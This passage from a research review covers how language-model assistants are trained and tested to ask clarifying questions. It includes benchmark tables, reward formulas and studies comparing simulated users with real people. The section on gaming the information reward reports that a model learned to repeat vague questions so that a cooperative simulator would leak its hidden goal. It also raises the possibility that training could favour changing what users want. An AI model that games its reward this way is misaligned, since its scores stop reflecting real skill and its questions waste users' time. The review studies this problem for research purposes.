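| Training | F1 overall | F1 after asking | Asked if ambiguous | Asked if clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No information reward | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| No bonus | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
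| Neither | 68.3 | 65.7 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The model learned when to ask mostly from the labels, while the information reward mainly improved what it asked. Each row is a single training run, so a gap of a few points could be chance. The full method also did well on questions about short passages (an F1 of 72.4, up from 63.8 after imitation alone) and on ambiguous search questions, where exact matches rose from 10.9% to 51.1%.

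When the model in training, rather than a frozen copy, estimated the probabilities, F1 fell to 60.7, well below the score with no information reward. Li and colleagues think this is because the measure then shifts with every update. But InfoPO and the method of Deng and colleagues both use the model in training, with reported gains, so the problem may depend on the rest of the set-up.

### How a model gamed its information reward

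In preliminary experiments, Deng and colleagues trained their model with τ-Bench's usual user simulator, which is very cooperative and is instructed to reveal its goal gradually. When the model asked something like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", the simulator responded by revealing the next part of its goal.

In the sneaker exchange, one vague question might bring out the order number, the next the colour and a third the gift card. Each reply would make the shopper's goal easier to predict, so each question would earn a high reward and become more likely. The model never had to work out what was missing, and it soon settled into repeating vague questions. These failed in harder cases, where the assistant needed a precise detail, and they made conversations loop unnaturally.

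The reward formula was working as designed, since the replies did reveal the user's goal. The trouble was a simulated user with a queue of secrets, ready to hand over the next one whenever the model asked for "more". (The hidden goal was fixed, so the model could exploit only what the user said. If a reward also depended on what users come to want, training could favour changing the user.)

As a remedy, Deng and colleagues wrote a stricter simulator for training. It answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or asks the assistant to be more specific. It gives details only in response to specific, relevant questions. If the model copies placeholder text from its own instructions, the simulator replies, "Who are you talking to?", which suggests that the model had been doing that too. The gains reported above come from training with this simulator and testing with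 the usual one.

CIGAsk's simulator also discourages vague questions. In one of its test cases, a user asks for an operating loss figure without saying which year. An untrained model asks for "more context", gets no new information and gives the wrong number. The trained model asks which period the user means and answers correctly.

The stricter simulator prevents the trick, but it isn't a realistic user either. People sometimes volunteer important facts when an assistant asks an open question, and open questions worked best in Handa and colleagues' test with live users. "Is there anything else I should know?" might prompt a hotel guest to mention a wheelchair. An assistant that always hears "No, that's all" in training can't learn when such a question is worth asking.

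The simulator's quality also matters because a good question earns little or no credit if the simulator answers it wrongly. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulator with two smaller open models. CIGAsk's F1 hardly changed with a 7B simulator, but fell from 79.5 to 67.7 with a 3B one. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, the 3B simulator's reply matched the user's intent only once. For example, when asked which period it meant, it replied "Fiscal Year 2019" when it should have said the first quarter to the second.

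Kong and colleagues looked for the same gaming in InfoPO. They labelled a question as targeted if it asked for a specific detail that mattered to the task, such as an order number, and as generic if it was a broad opener. They then examined the 10% of turns with the highest information reward.

| | InfoPO | InfoPO without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
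| Generic questions among the top turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward of a targeted question | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average reward of a generic question | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, the information reward kept a fixed weight throughout training. Generic questions then earned more reward on average than targeted ones, and conversations grew longer. With the gate, targeted questions did better even when the replies were equally long. So tying the information reward to the result of the task seems to protect against vague questions. But this test wouldn't detect a subtler fault, where the assistant asks a precise question about a detail that makes no difference to that particular user.

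### Comparing a question with no question

In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure the difference directly. At a point in a practice conversation, a fixed procedure lists up to six things the assistant could ask about. The program then plays out the rest of the conversation five times, with the same user and policy. The assistant continues freely in two runs, starts with a question that looks promising in two others, and starts with a different question from the list in the fifth.

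Let h be the conversation so far and z the thing to ask about. Q(h, z) is the expected result if the assistant first asks about z, and V(h) is the expected result if it goes on by itself. The *residual query value* is

Q(h, z) − V(h).

If both runs that begin with the question succeed, and one of the two without it does, the estimated residual value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The assistant can still ask questions in the latter runs, so the residual value measures only what this question adds to what the assistant would have done anyway.

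The choice between two flights is Huang and colleagues' own example. A question about airlines has a residual value of 0, because both flights are on the same airline. The value of asking when the user has to arrive depends on how well the assistant can use the answer, so it changes during training. Suppose that each flight is equally likely to be the right one. The numbers might develop like this:

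| What the assistant has learned | Q | V | Residual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ignores the answer and books either flight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| It uses the answer but rarely thinks to ask | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It usually asks about arrival times by itself | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The user's reply contains the same information in every row. The ordinary value of information would also be the same, because it assumes the assistant makes the best possible use of the reply. Residual query value can even be negative if the assistant misunderstands the reply and makes a worse booking than it would have without asking.

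CLEAT trains two models on these comparisons. One is the assistant, whose advantage in each run is the result minus the average result of going on alone. The other is a small controller that learns to predict the residual value of each possible question. During training, the controller helps choose which questions to try, and the program corrects for trying some more often than others. After each round, the program updates the controller with new comparisons. In use, the system asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above 0.

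With at most two runs of each kind, a single comparison is even noisier than one based on CollabLLM's three continuations, so the controller has to average over many conversations. CLEAT subtracts a penalty for asking only where a benchmark specifies one. Otherwise, any predicted improvement is enough to justify a question.

A paired comparison wouldn't solve the problem of simulated users that reveal too much, either. If a vague question gets the simulator to reveal hidden information that helps the assistant finish the task, the question really does improve the simulated result. CLEAT is partly protected because its controller can choose only from specific topics, and a fixed procedure determines how the questions are worded.

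### What an answer reveals and what it improves

Kong and colleagues tested a version of InfoPO that rewarded only information and ignored the task result. With Qwen2.5-7B, its average score was 0.312, a little better than the untrained model's 0.267. With Qwen3-4B, it was 0.319, slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.326. Full InfoPO reached 0.455 and 0.481 on the same two models, so most of its benefit depended on also using the task result.

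Huang and colleagues compared the kinds of reward using the same base model, Qwen3-4B. "Information gain" in the table is a reward based on the work of Deng and colleagues. The figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO, task result only | Information gain | InfoPO | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7 | 42.3 | 43.8 | 35.4 | 63.7 |
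| Explaining a puzzle | 18.0 | 29.0 | 28.6 | 25.5 | 29.8 |
| Guessing a hidden target | 49.1 | 54.9 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 57.7 |
| Customer service, airline | 23.8 | 24.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Customer service, retail | 20.9 | 27.5 | 18.0 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| Customer service, telecom | 20.0 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 22.5 | 24.9 |
| Judging whether to ask (IN3) | 65.7 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 84.0 |
| AskBench, missing details | 38.7 | 39.7 | 42.9 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
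| AskBench, false claims | 57.2 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 60.2 | 61.3 |

CLEAT scored highest on all nine tests, and on a tenth with a different scale. The information rewards had no clear advantage over plain GRPO. Across all ten tests, the information-gain reward beat GRPO on five and lost on five, while InfoPO beat GRPO on six and lost on four. The information rewards helped most on AskBench, where the assistant's main job is to find out what is missing. On travel planning, InfoPO scored nearly 7 points lower than GRPO.

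CLEAT's lead has several possible explanations. Huang and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and in this comparison only CLEAT had a controller to help it choose questions at test time. Without the controller, the trained assistant still scored 59.5% on travel planning, ahead of every rival. The strongest rival, at 50.5%, was trained to imitate example conversations rather than with an information reward. For AskBench and IN3, CLEAT's measure of a good result also included points for resolving missing requirements, so its reward on those tests was partly a rubric reward.

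Huang and colleagues isolated the difference better in another experiment, which kept the rest of CLEAT the same but used estimated information gain, rather than residual value, to decide which questions to try in training. The assistant still learned from the task results. Residual value led to higher scores in all six settings. Compared with no guidance, information gain helped in four settings but lowered the airline score by 3.3 points and the telecom score by 2.0. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the assistant needed to finish the task. In a separate test, they stopped updating the controller after its first round of training, and scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points. A drop would be expected if the value of a question changes as the assistant improves.

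The information a user's answer reveals is a useful training signal when task results provide none, as in early training on long tasks, but it is a poor final measure of whether a question was worth asking. How much the question improves the result is a better measure, but it is much harder to obtain because it requires several versions of the same conversation with the same user. This is easy with a simulator and practically impossible with a person.

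## When should an assistant ask, and when should it act?

In CLEAT, Huang and colleagues use comparisons to estimate how much a question improves the result. Whether the improvement justifies asking also depends on the user and the task. A programmer at her desk might lose ten seconds answering a coding agent's question. If she is at lunch, the same question could waste an hour, because the agent may sit idle until she comes back.

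Acting without asking can waste much more than an hour. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gave coding agents 100 jobs building software from scratch for a client who had left out some requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna's implementation score was 6% when it couldn't contact the client, 49% when it could ask questions and 75% when it had all the requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash scored 5% without contact and 39% with questions. Asking closed 62% of the gap between having no contact and having all the requirements for Luna, and about half of it for GLM.

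A clarifying question is more useful when it could prevent a permanent mistake. If an assistant drafts an email in the wrong tone, the user can fix it in a minute, but not after the assistant has sent it to 5,000 customers. A question about tone is therefore far more useful just before sending than just before drafting.

### Why one rate of asking can't suit everyone

In the first hotel example, the answer about step-free access was worth 1.4. Suppose being asked takes off 0.5 for the half of guests who have time to chat and 3 for the half who are running for a train. If the assistant asks everyone, it gains 0.9 with each patient guest and loses 1.6 with each hurried one, an average loss of 0.35. Asking a random half of the guests only halves that loss. If the assistant has to ask every guest with the same probability, the best probability is therefore zero, even though the question is worth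 asking for half the guests. An assistant that could tell the two groups apart would ask only the patient guests and gain an average of 0.45 across all guests.

The value of asking also depends on the task. A guest can correct a mistake in a free-cancellation booking later, so the answer to a clarifying question is worth less. If the booking is non-refundable, it may be worth asking even the guest who is running for a train.

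### Putting a price on each question

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a single model to adjust to such differences. Its prompt states two prices, α for each clarifying question and β for each word of the final answer. The reward for a conversation is

R = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer,

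with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The model can guess, hedge or ask.

Suppose someone asks what "offside" means in football. There is an 85% chance that they mean soccer, and covering the American game as well would take 50 more words. If a right answer scores 100 and a wrong one 0, and we ignore the words that every answer needs, the expected rewards are:

| Price of a question (α) | Price of a word (β) | Guess soccer | Cover both | Ask |
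|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 85 | 95 | **98** |
| 20 | 0.1 | 85 | **95** | 80 |
| 20 | 0.7 | **85** | 65 | 80 |

The request and the assistant's belief are the same in each row, but the best action changes. A voice assistant could set a high penalty per word when the user is driving, since a long spoken answer is hard to follow.

Gemma 2 9B was trained on ambiguous search questions and questions about financial tables. In each of three rounds, it held 192 conversations for each meaning of a question, with randomly chosen penalties. For each pair of penalties, a program found the sequence of moves with the highest average reward across the meanings. The model then learned to imitate the best conversations that followed this sequence. Averaging across meanings keeps the model from imitating lucky guesses.

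The table shows how often three models asked a question on the search task. The two Gemini models had the prices in their prompts but no special training.

| Model | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |

The trained model asked less often as the penalty for asking rose, and it adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked twice as often at the highest penalty as it did with no penalty. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often as the penalty rose, but only by about 11 points.

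Training also improved the model's answers. On ambiguous questions about financial tables, the trained model's F1 was 65.7, compared with 52.3 for the untrained model when it always answered directly and 62.7 when it always asked first. Part of the gain came from learning how to answer, since training on direct answers alone raised F1 to 57.6. On clear questions, the trained model scored 79.5, while always asking lowered the untrained model's score from 71.5 to 68.9.

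The model was much better at adjusting how often it asked overall than at choosing the right conversations to ask in. Berant and colleagues looked at cases where raising the penalty for asking from 0 to 20 should have changed whether the model asked. It made the correct change in 45% of these cases on search questions and 62% on financial ones. It also asked for clarification on roughly a quarter of the search questions that were already clear.

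Someone still has to decide how much to penalize the assistant for asking a question. Berant and colleagues supply this penalty as a number and leave it to future work to infer it from a user's preferences or feedback. They also allow at most one question per conversation, so the model never has to decide whether a second question would annoy the user more than the first.

### Which facts matter, and which can users supply?

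An assistant that knows how useful an answer must be to justify asking still has to find a question that meets that standard. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this for software repairs in *Asking What Matters*. They had GPT-5 remove some kinds of information from each of 500 real issue reports in SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test for coding agents. Across 700 shortened reports, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

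The researchers used Shapley values to find out which kinds of information mattered most. These measure how much a piece of information changes the predicted chance of success, averaged over the combinations of other information that might accompany it. Details of the error scored highest, at 0.183, followed by guidance on how to write the fix, at 0.098, while a description of the expected behaviour scored 0.057. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is tentative. How often people leave something out seems to be a poor guide to its importance. Software versions were missing from only 3% of the vaguest reports, yet they had a comparatively high score.

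Even a question about an important fact is useless if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the answer appeared in the full report but not in the shortened one. A user can probably name their Python version or share the error output, but probably doesn't know the order in which a program's internal components run. When models asked more questions, a smaller share were answerable, and the agent's success rate levelled off.

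They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to write a set of questions before the coding agent starts work. The reward is the average of four scores:

- the share of questions that the report hasn't already answered;
- the share that are neither generic nor repetitive;
- the share that the user can answer;
- the average importance of the kinds of information requested, based on the Shapley values.

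A set of questions that did badly on either of the first two scores earned nothing. Otherwise, the model could have earned easy points by asking for facts already in the report. Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't reward successful repairs because each attempt can take a coding agent 30 steps, which would have made training far too slow.

They tested CLARITI on 250 shortened reports, with GPT-5 playing the user.

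| Who wrote the questions | Issues solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the importance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| Nobody, with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by three issues, which is effectively a tie, but it needed 41% fewer questions. In one case, a user reported unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example that reproduced the problem and the software versions. GPT-5 asked four questions, including whether the spaces were explicit or came from "TeX glue", a detail of the typesetting system that few users would know.

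Even so, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, similar to GPT-5's share. A user would get roughly three questions and be able to answer one. Success fell to 24.4% in the version without the answerability score, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue from this that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's instructions. Something else probably went wrong as well, because 34% of that version's questions were still answerable, about the same share as for GPT-5 nano, whose questions raised success to 29.6%.

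CLARITI has no adjustable penalty for each question it asks. It sometimes asks nothing, as it did with one report for which GPT-5 wrote only unanswerable questions. This restraint seems to be a by-product of penalizing bad questions, so it wouldn't lead the model to ask a busy user fewer questions than a patient one.

### Facts that only sound important

CLARITI's importance scores are averages, but an error message might be essential for one repair and irrelevant to the next. In planning problems, such as assigning nurses or routing vans, an optimization program can calculate how much a fact is worth in a particular case. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to build Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks.

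In one task, an agent has to plan door-to-door rides with two vehicles. According to its records, vehicle 1 must return by 11:40, but today the deadline is 10:00. Only the operator, who is either a person or simulated, knows this. The agent can ask questions before it submits a plan, and it knows that its first plan will be carried out.

A plan's loss is 0 if no plan could do better and 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise, the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to 1. The *regret* of not knowing a fact is then

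min over all plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't).

The agent picks the plan whose worse outcome is least bad, and the regret is the loss in that outcome. If one plan is best either way, the regret is 0 and asking can't improve the decision. In the first hotel example, the safest booking is Y. At worst, it gives the guest 7 when X would have given 10, so the regret of not knowing about access is 0.3. The regret of not knowing about decor is 0.

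Unlike the value of information, regret ignores probabilities. It would still be 0.3 if only one guest in a thousand needed step-free access, although asking every guest would then hardly be worth it. Regret therefore identifies facts that could matter, but to decide whether to ask, the assistant also needs to estimate how likely those facts are and how much of a burden the question would be.

A fact can change the result without changing the decision. In a task about blending candy, a rise in the price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend the same, so not knowing the new price does no harm. The price of maltose does change the best blend, and the regret of not knowing it is 0.093.

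How useful a fact is also depends on what else the agent knows. In the ride-planning task, the regret of not knowing vehicle 1's new deadline is 0.353 if the agent has only its records, but 0.007 if it knows all the other hidden facts. For a 25-minute limit on each ride, the regret instead rises from 0 to 0.141 when the agent knows the other facts. An agent that valued questions one at a time would not ask about the ride limit, just as the short-sighted hotel assistant never asked about the car or the walking.

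Tang and colleagues paired facts that affect the best plan with "twins", similar facts that don't. For example, vehicle 2 also has a new deadline, but the best plan is the same with or without it. An agent that understands its plan should ask about vehicle 1 but not vehicle 2.

Four frontier models were poor at this. They uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins, a difference of only 5 to 11 percentage points per model. Between 58% and 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5–28% when they had every fact from the start. The best model's average loss rose from 0.03 with all the facts to 0.60 when it had to ask. The models could plan well when fully informed, so most of the loss came from their questions. On the larger tasks, asking more questions didn't fix the first plan.

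The operator reveals nothing when asked a vague question such as "Any other constraints?", like the stricter simulator of Deng and colleagues. This probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they would in an office, where a dispatcher might well mention the 10:00 deadline.

The models recovered much of the loss when the operator rejected the first plan and let them revise it. In a trial with 19 people as operators, 32.9% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 7.6% of its final plans. Acting first and fixing the plan later is therefore reasonable if the operator can reject the plan before anyone acts on it, but it is a bad policy once the vans have left.

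### When Claude Code stops to ask

In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, including how often the agent stops to ask a question. The figures on task difficulty come from 500,000 interactive sessions, according to captions reproduced by MarketNews. Claude asked more often as tasks became more complex, and more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The software company Cosmic reports that on the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

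Anthropic also sorted the stops and interruptions by reason. Blockchain News lists the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of its stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information | 21% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% |

Only about one in eight of Claude's stops were to clear up a vague request, the problem that most research on clarifying questions addresses. Far more often, Claude stopped to have the user choose among several approaches it had found. These choices resemble the shortlists that Viappiani and Boutilier studied, and they may become apparent only once the work is under way.

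When users interrupted Claude, 32% of the time they did so to supply missing technical context. Some of these users may have been giving Claude a fact it should have asked for. Another 17% of the time, users interrupted because Claude was slow or doing too much.

Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The data can't show whether it is, because nobody reran the same sessions without the questions. Complex tasks involve more decisions, so an agent that stopped at random decisions might also ask more often on harder tasks. The results from Ask2Decide give reason for doubt, since the models there asked many questions about facts that made no difference.

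The data also suggest that users want different things. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki, people with about ten sessions behind them interrupt Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users do so in around 9%. Experienced users also let Claude run without approving each step and intervene when something looks wrong. They might prefer an agent that states its assumption and carries on, while a newcomer who approves every step might welcome a question. How often an assistant should ask probably also changes as models improve. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

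### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. The defaults in the first version, from 2024, included "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). That left most of the decision about when to ask to the model. The version of 29 October 2026 gives more detail. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants its models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

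Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that if a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the likely meanings where it can. It should ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection or might want to know about a new opportunity.

The rules are stricter when the model's actions affect the world. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the model needs explicit and specific permission for some side effects, including any that would burden the user far more than the request naturally implies or harm other people beyond what social norms accept. The model should also point out trade-offs between cost, speed and quality where they matter. Users can waive this principle with a clear instruction, which they couldn't do under the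 August version of the Model Spec. In effect, a user who hates interruptions can have the model ask less often before acting.

OpenAI also tells its models to remember preferences and corrections from earlier conversations, so that users don't have to repeat them. A remembered preference can make a question unnecessary, but it can also mislead the model. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts both ordering the cake straight away and flatly refusing as mistakes. The model should ask if this is a deliberate exception or if the user would rather wait a little before deciding.

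The Spec requires a model to distinguish what a user has said from what the model has inferred. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, a model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will later decide as a decision the user has already made.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model should approach questions objectively by default. A user can ask it to argue from a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that preference from what it thinks the user wants to hear. If a user asks for help with something they have said they want to learn, the model should briefly explain the trade-off, without lecturing, and let them choose between handing over the task and working on it together.

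Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The lava cake example seems open to this objection, because the user had given an explicit earlier instruction, the question takes a few seconds to answer, and waiting does no harm. A harder case would be an agent halfway through a long job that faces a choice while the user is asleep, when reversing that choice would be tedious but possible. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

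Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and says that Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its statement of how Claude should act and why, emphasises character and virtue. For clarifying questions, the main practical difference may be how easily outsiders can check the behaviour. Anyone can test whether a model got explicit permission before causing a large side effect, but it is harder to test whether it showed good character in deciding not to wake the user.

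## Do trained questions help real people?

Most of the training gains described so far come from conversations with simulated users. A simulated user always has a clear goal, answers as many questions as the program allows, rarely misunderstands them, and never quits the conversation in frustration. A model could therefore learn to ask questions that work well in simulation but confuse or annoy real people.

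### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models as the customer in the 165 tasks of τ-Bench, the customer-service test. The agent was always GPT-5.2. GPT-4o, which Li and colleagues used as the simulated user for CIGAsk, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give full details straight away and were less likely to blame the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, and more often with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, in up to 77.8% of tasks.

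The people in this study also worked from written instructions, so they knew their goals about as well as the simulators did. Real customers may know their goals less well, so they could differ from simulators even more. Telling a simulator to act more like a person isn't an easy fix either. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini instructions based on their findings, its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100 on a small set of 50 tasks.

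In real chatbot conversations, people reveal about 56% of their goal in the first message. Language models instructed to play the user, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, reveal 70–77%, according to Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*. An assistant that trains with such talkative users gets less practice at noticing what is missing. Gul and colleagues trained their own simulator against a second model that tried to tell its messages from real ones. They counted a conversation as valid if it covered at least 80% of the goal, ended properly and was classified as real by at least one of three detectors. Their simulator's conversations were valid 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations.

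People also often keep their dissatisfaction to themselves. For *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), Naous, Boutilier and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro label more than 238,000 follow-up messages from real ChatGPT users. About 14% criticised the previous answer, 1% praised it and 85% did neither. A user who gets an incomplete answer may just rephrase the request. The researchers therefore trained simulators to write a private reaction and a rating from 1 to 5 before each message. In their tests, assistants trained with these simulators did better than assistants trained with models that were only told to act like users. But the private reactions in the training data are Gemini's guesses, because nobody asked the users what they thought.

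Simulated users can also be harder to please than real people. In one case from *MIMESIS*, a person practising English small talk accepted the assistant's explanation and carried on chatting, while three frontier models in the same role picked out its inconsistencies. In another, a customer reluctant to share personal details questioned the request but then shared them, while the paper's own simulator kept refusing and asked to be transferred.

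The errors also vary with the task and the person. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks from τ-Bench according to how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded in five simulated runs. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had failed in all five runs, and in only 39.0% of attempts at tasks it had completed in three. Some of the first gap is expected, because five failures can be partly bad luck and a success rate of zero can only rise. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% by speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results predicted the second group's results less accurately. An assistant that learns from one simulator may therefore learn to ask questions that suit some people better than others.

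Some designers make their simulators unrealistic on purpose. The simulated user in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) answers only from a fixed list of preferences and replies to any other question with "Please proceed with your best judgment". This lets researchers compare models under the same conditions, and the paper says the simulator isn't meant to closely imitate a real user.

### Does a more lifelike simulator train a better assistant?

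In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the simulated user each copy talked to. One simulator was a larger model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after training on messages real people had sent to ChatGPT. Judge models scored each conversation, and these scores were the reward.

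Practising with the role-player raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks, they preferred this assistant to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, which is about chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more lifelike simulator to the untrained version 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time. Using a bigger model as the simulator significantly improved the assistant only with the lifelike simulator.

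This is strong evidence that a reward can rise without making a difference to users. It is weaker evidence about clarifying questions, because participants saw replies from two assistants side by side at each turn and picked the one they preferred, so a question was judged against a draft before it could lead to a better one. Suh and colleagues also rewarded the general quality of the conversation rather than questions in particular.

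The result doesn't rule out training with a role-player either. CollabLLM also trained with one, and its 201 writers rated it well. The next study used one too, but rewarded something a program could check.

### Recovering hidden details

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B to ask people about pictures they wanted. They started with long descriptions of photographs, each with at least 20 separate details. Every practice conversation had four steps:

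1. The program hid between 1 and 15 details, choosing important ones more often, and a language model rewrote the rest as a short request.
2. The assistant asked one question for each hidden detail, without knowing in advance how many there were. A simulated user with the full description answered only what the assistant asked.
3. The assistant wrote a new description from the request and the answers.
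4. A judge model checked whether each hidden detail was in the new description.

The reward was

number of hidden details recovered / number of details hidden.

If the program hid ten details and the new description contained seven, the reward was 0.7. Training used a version of GRPO with 32 conversations for each request. A detail that is easy to guess appears in most of the 32, so it raises the group's average reward and earns little credit.

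Pranav M R and colleagues present this as a way to maximise the value of information, but the reward, like AskBench's rubric, gives every detail the same weight. When they also scored the results with importance weights from a language model, the ranking of the assistants stayed the same. The ranking therefore doesn't seem to depend on equal weighting, though the language model's weights may not match what matters to the user in a picture.

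On 78 new pictures, the trained assistant recovered 78.2% of the hidden details, compared with 27.7% for the untrained one. Without asking questions, they recovered 13.6% and 14.8%, so training hadn't made the model better at guessing. Training may have improved how the model uses answers as well as how it asks questions, because it also trained the model to write the final description.

The assistant was worse at deciding when to stop asking. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it asked fewer than the number of hidden details, and it recovered less. Training with impatient users didn't help either. The researchers built a second simulator that stopped answering at a random point and was more likely to stop as the conversation went on. In tests with this impatient user, the assistant that had trained with it recovered 65.9% of the details, while the one that had trained with the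 patient user recovered 69.1%.

### Seventy-six people and a photograph

The same researchers then ran a preregistered trial, publishing their plan before they collected the data. Their analysis covers 76 people and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph and wrote a request for a picture that would match it. The assistant asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, until the participant chose to stop. It then wrote a description, and an image generator made the picture. Everyone did three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one, in random order.

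An embedding model, which turns text or images into lists of numbers that a program can compare, measured how similar each result was to the original. The gains in the table are improvements over the participant's first request.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity, picture to photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Gain in similarity, final text to full description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
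| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The trained assistant's questions led to better matches with about two fewer answers, and each round was about a minute and a half shorter. This is the clearest evidence so far that questions learned from a simulated user can work with people. The benefit seems to come from the exchange, because the trained assistant had no significant advantage in rounds where people answered at most one question.

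The trained assistant asked fewer questions, but people didn't have less to read and write, because its questions were about 21 words longer and their answers about 17 words longer. The reward counted details and ignored length, so it favored questions that drew out several details at once. Some of the time saved may have been waiting time, since the trained assistant generated about half as many tokens per round, mostly because it reasoned less before each question.

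The impatient simulator stopped at random, however good the questions were, but real people stopped sooner with the better assistant. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough. Longer questions might also have put some of them off. Participants answered a median of only three questions per round, even though they expected a bonus for a good match.

In the trial, the assistant never had to decide whether to ask, because it always asked another question until the participant stopped it. The trial compared it only with the same model before training, not with a stronger assistant or a different way of asking. The similarity scores also can't show whether people liked the pictures more, or how much they would notice a gain of 0.0160.

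Above all, participants had a fixed target. They could look at the photograph whenever the assistant asked about it, much as the simulated user could consult the full description. Someone who asks for a picture of a family at breakfast has no photograph to check, and may not have thought about the table. The trial shows that people can pass on details they can see, but it is harder to find out what someone wants when they aren't sure themselves.

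### Coaches that kept asking

Better benchmark results don't guarantee more satisfied users. In the τ-Bench study, Zhou and colleagues asked people whether the agent had done what they wanted. People said it had in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check marked as failures. They also judged 33% of the conversations it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. The check accepts only one exact final state of the database, so it can reject other good outcomes, and it doesn't measure how the conversation felt.

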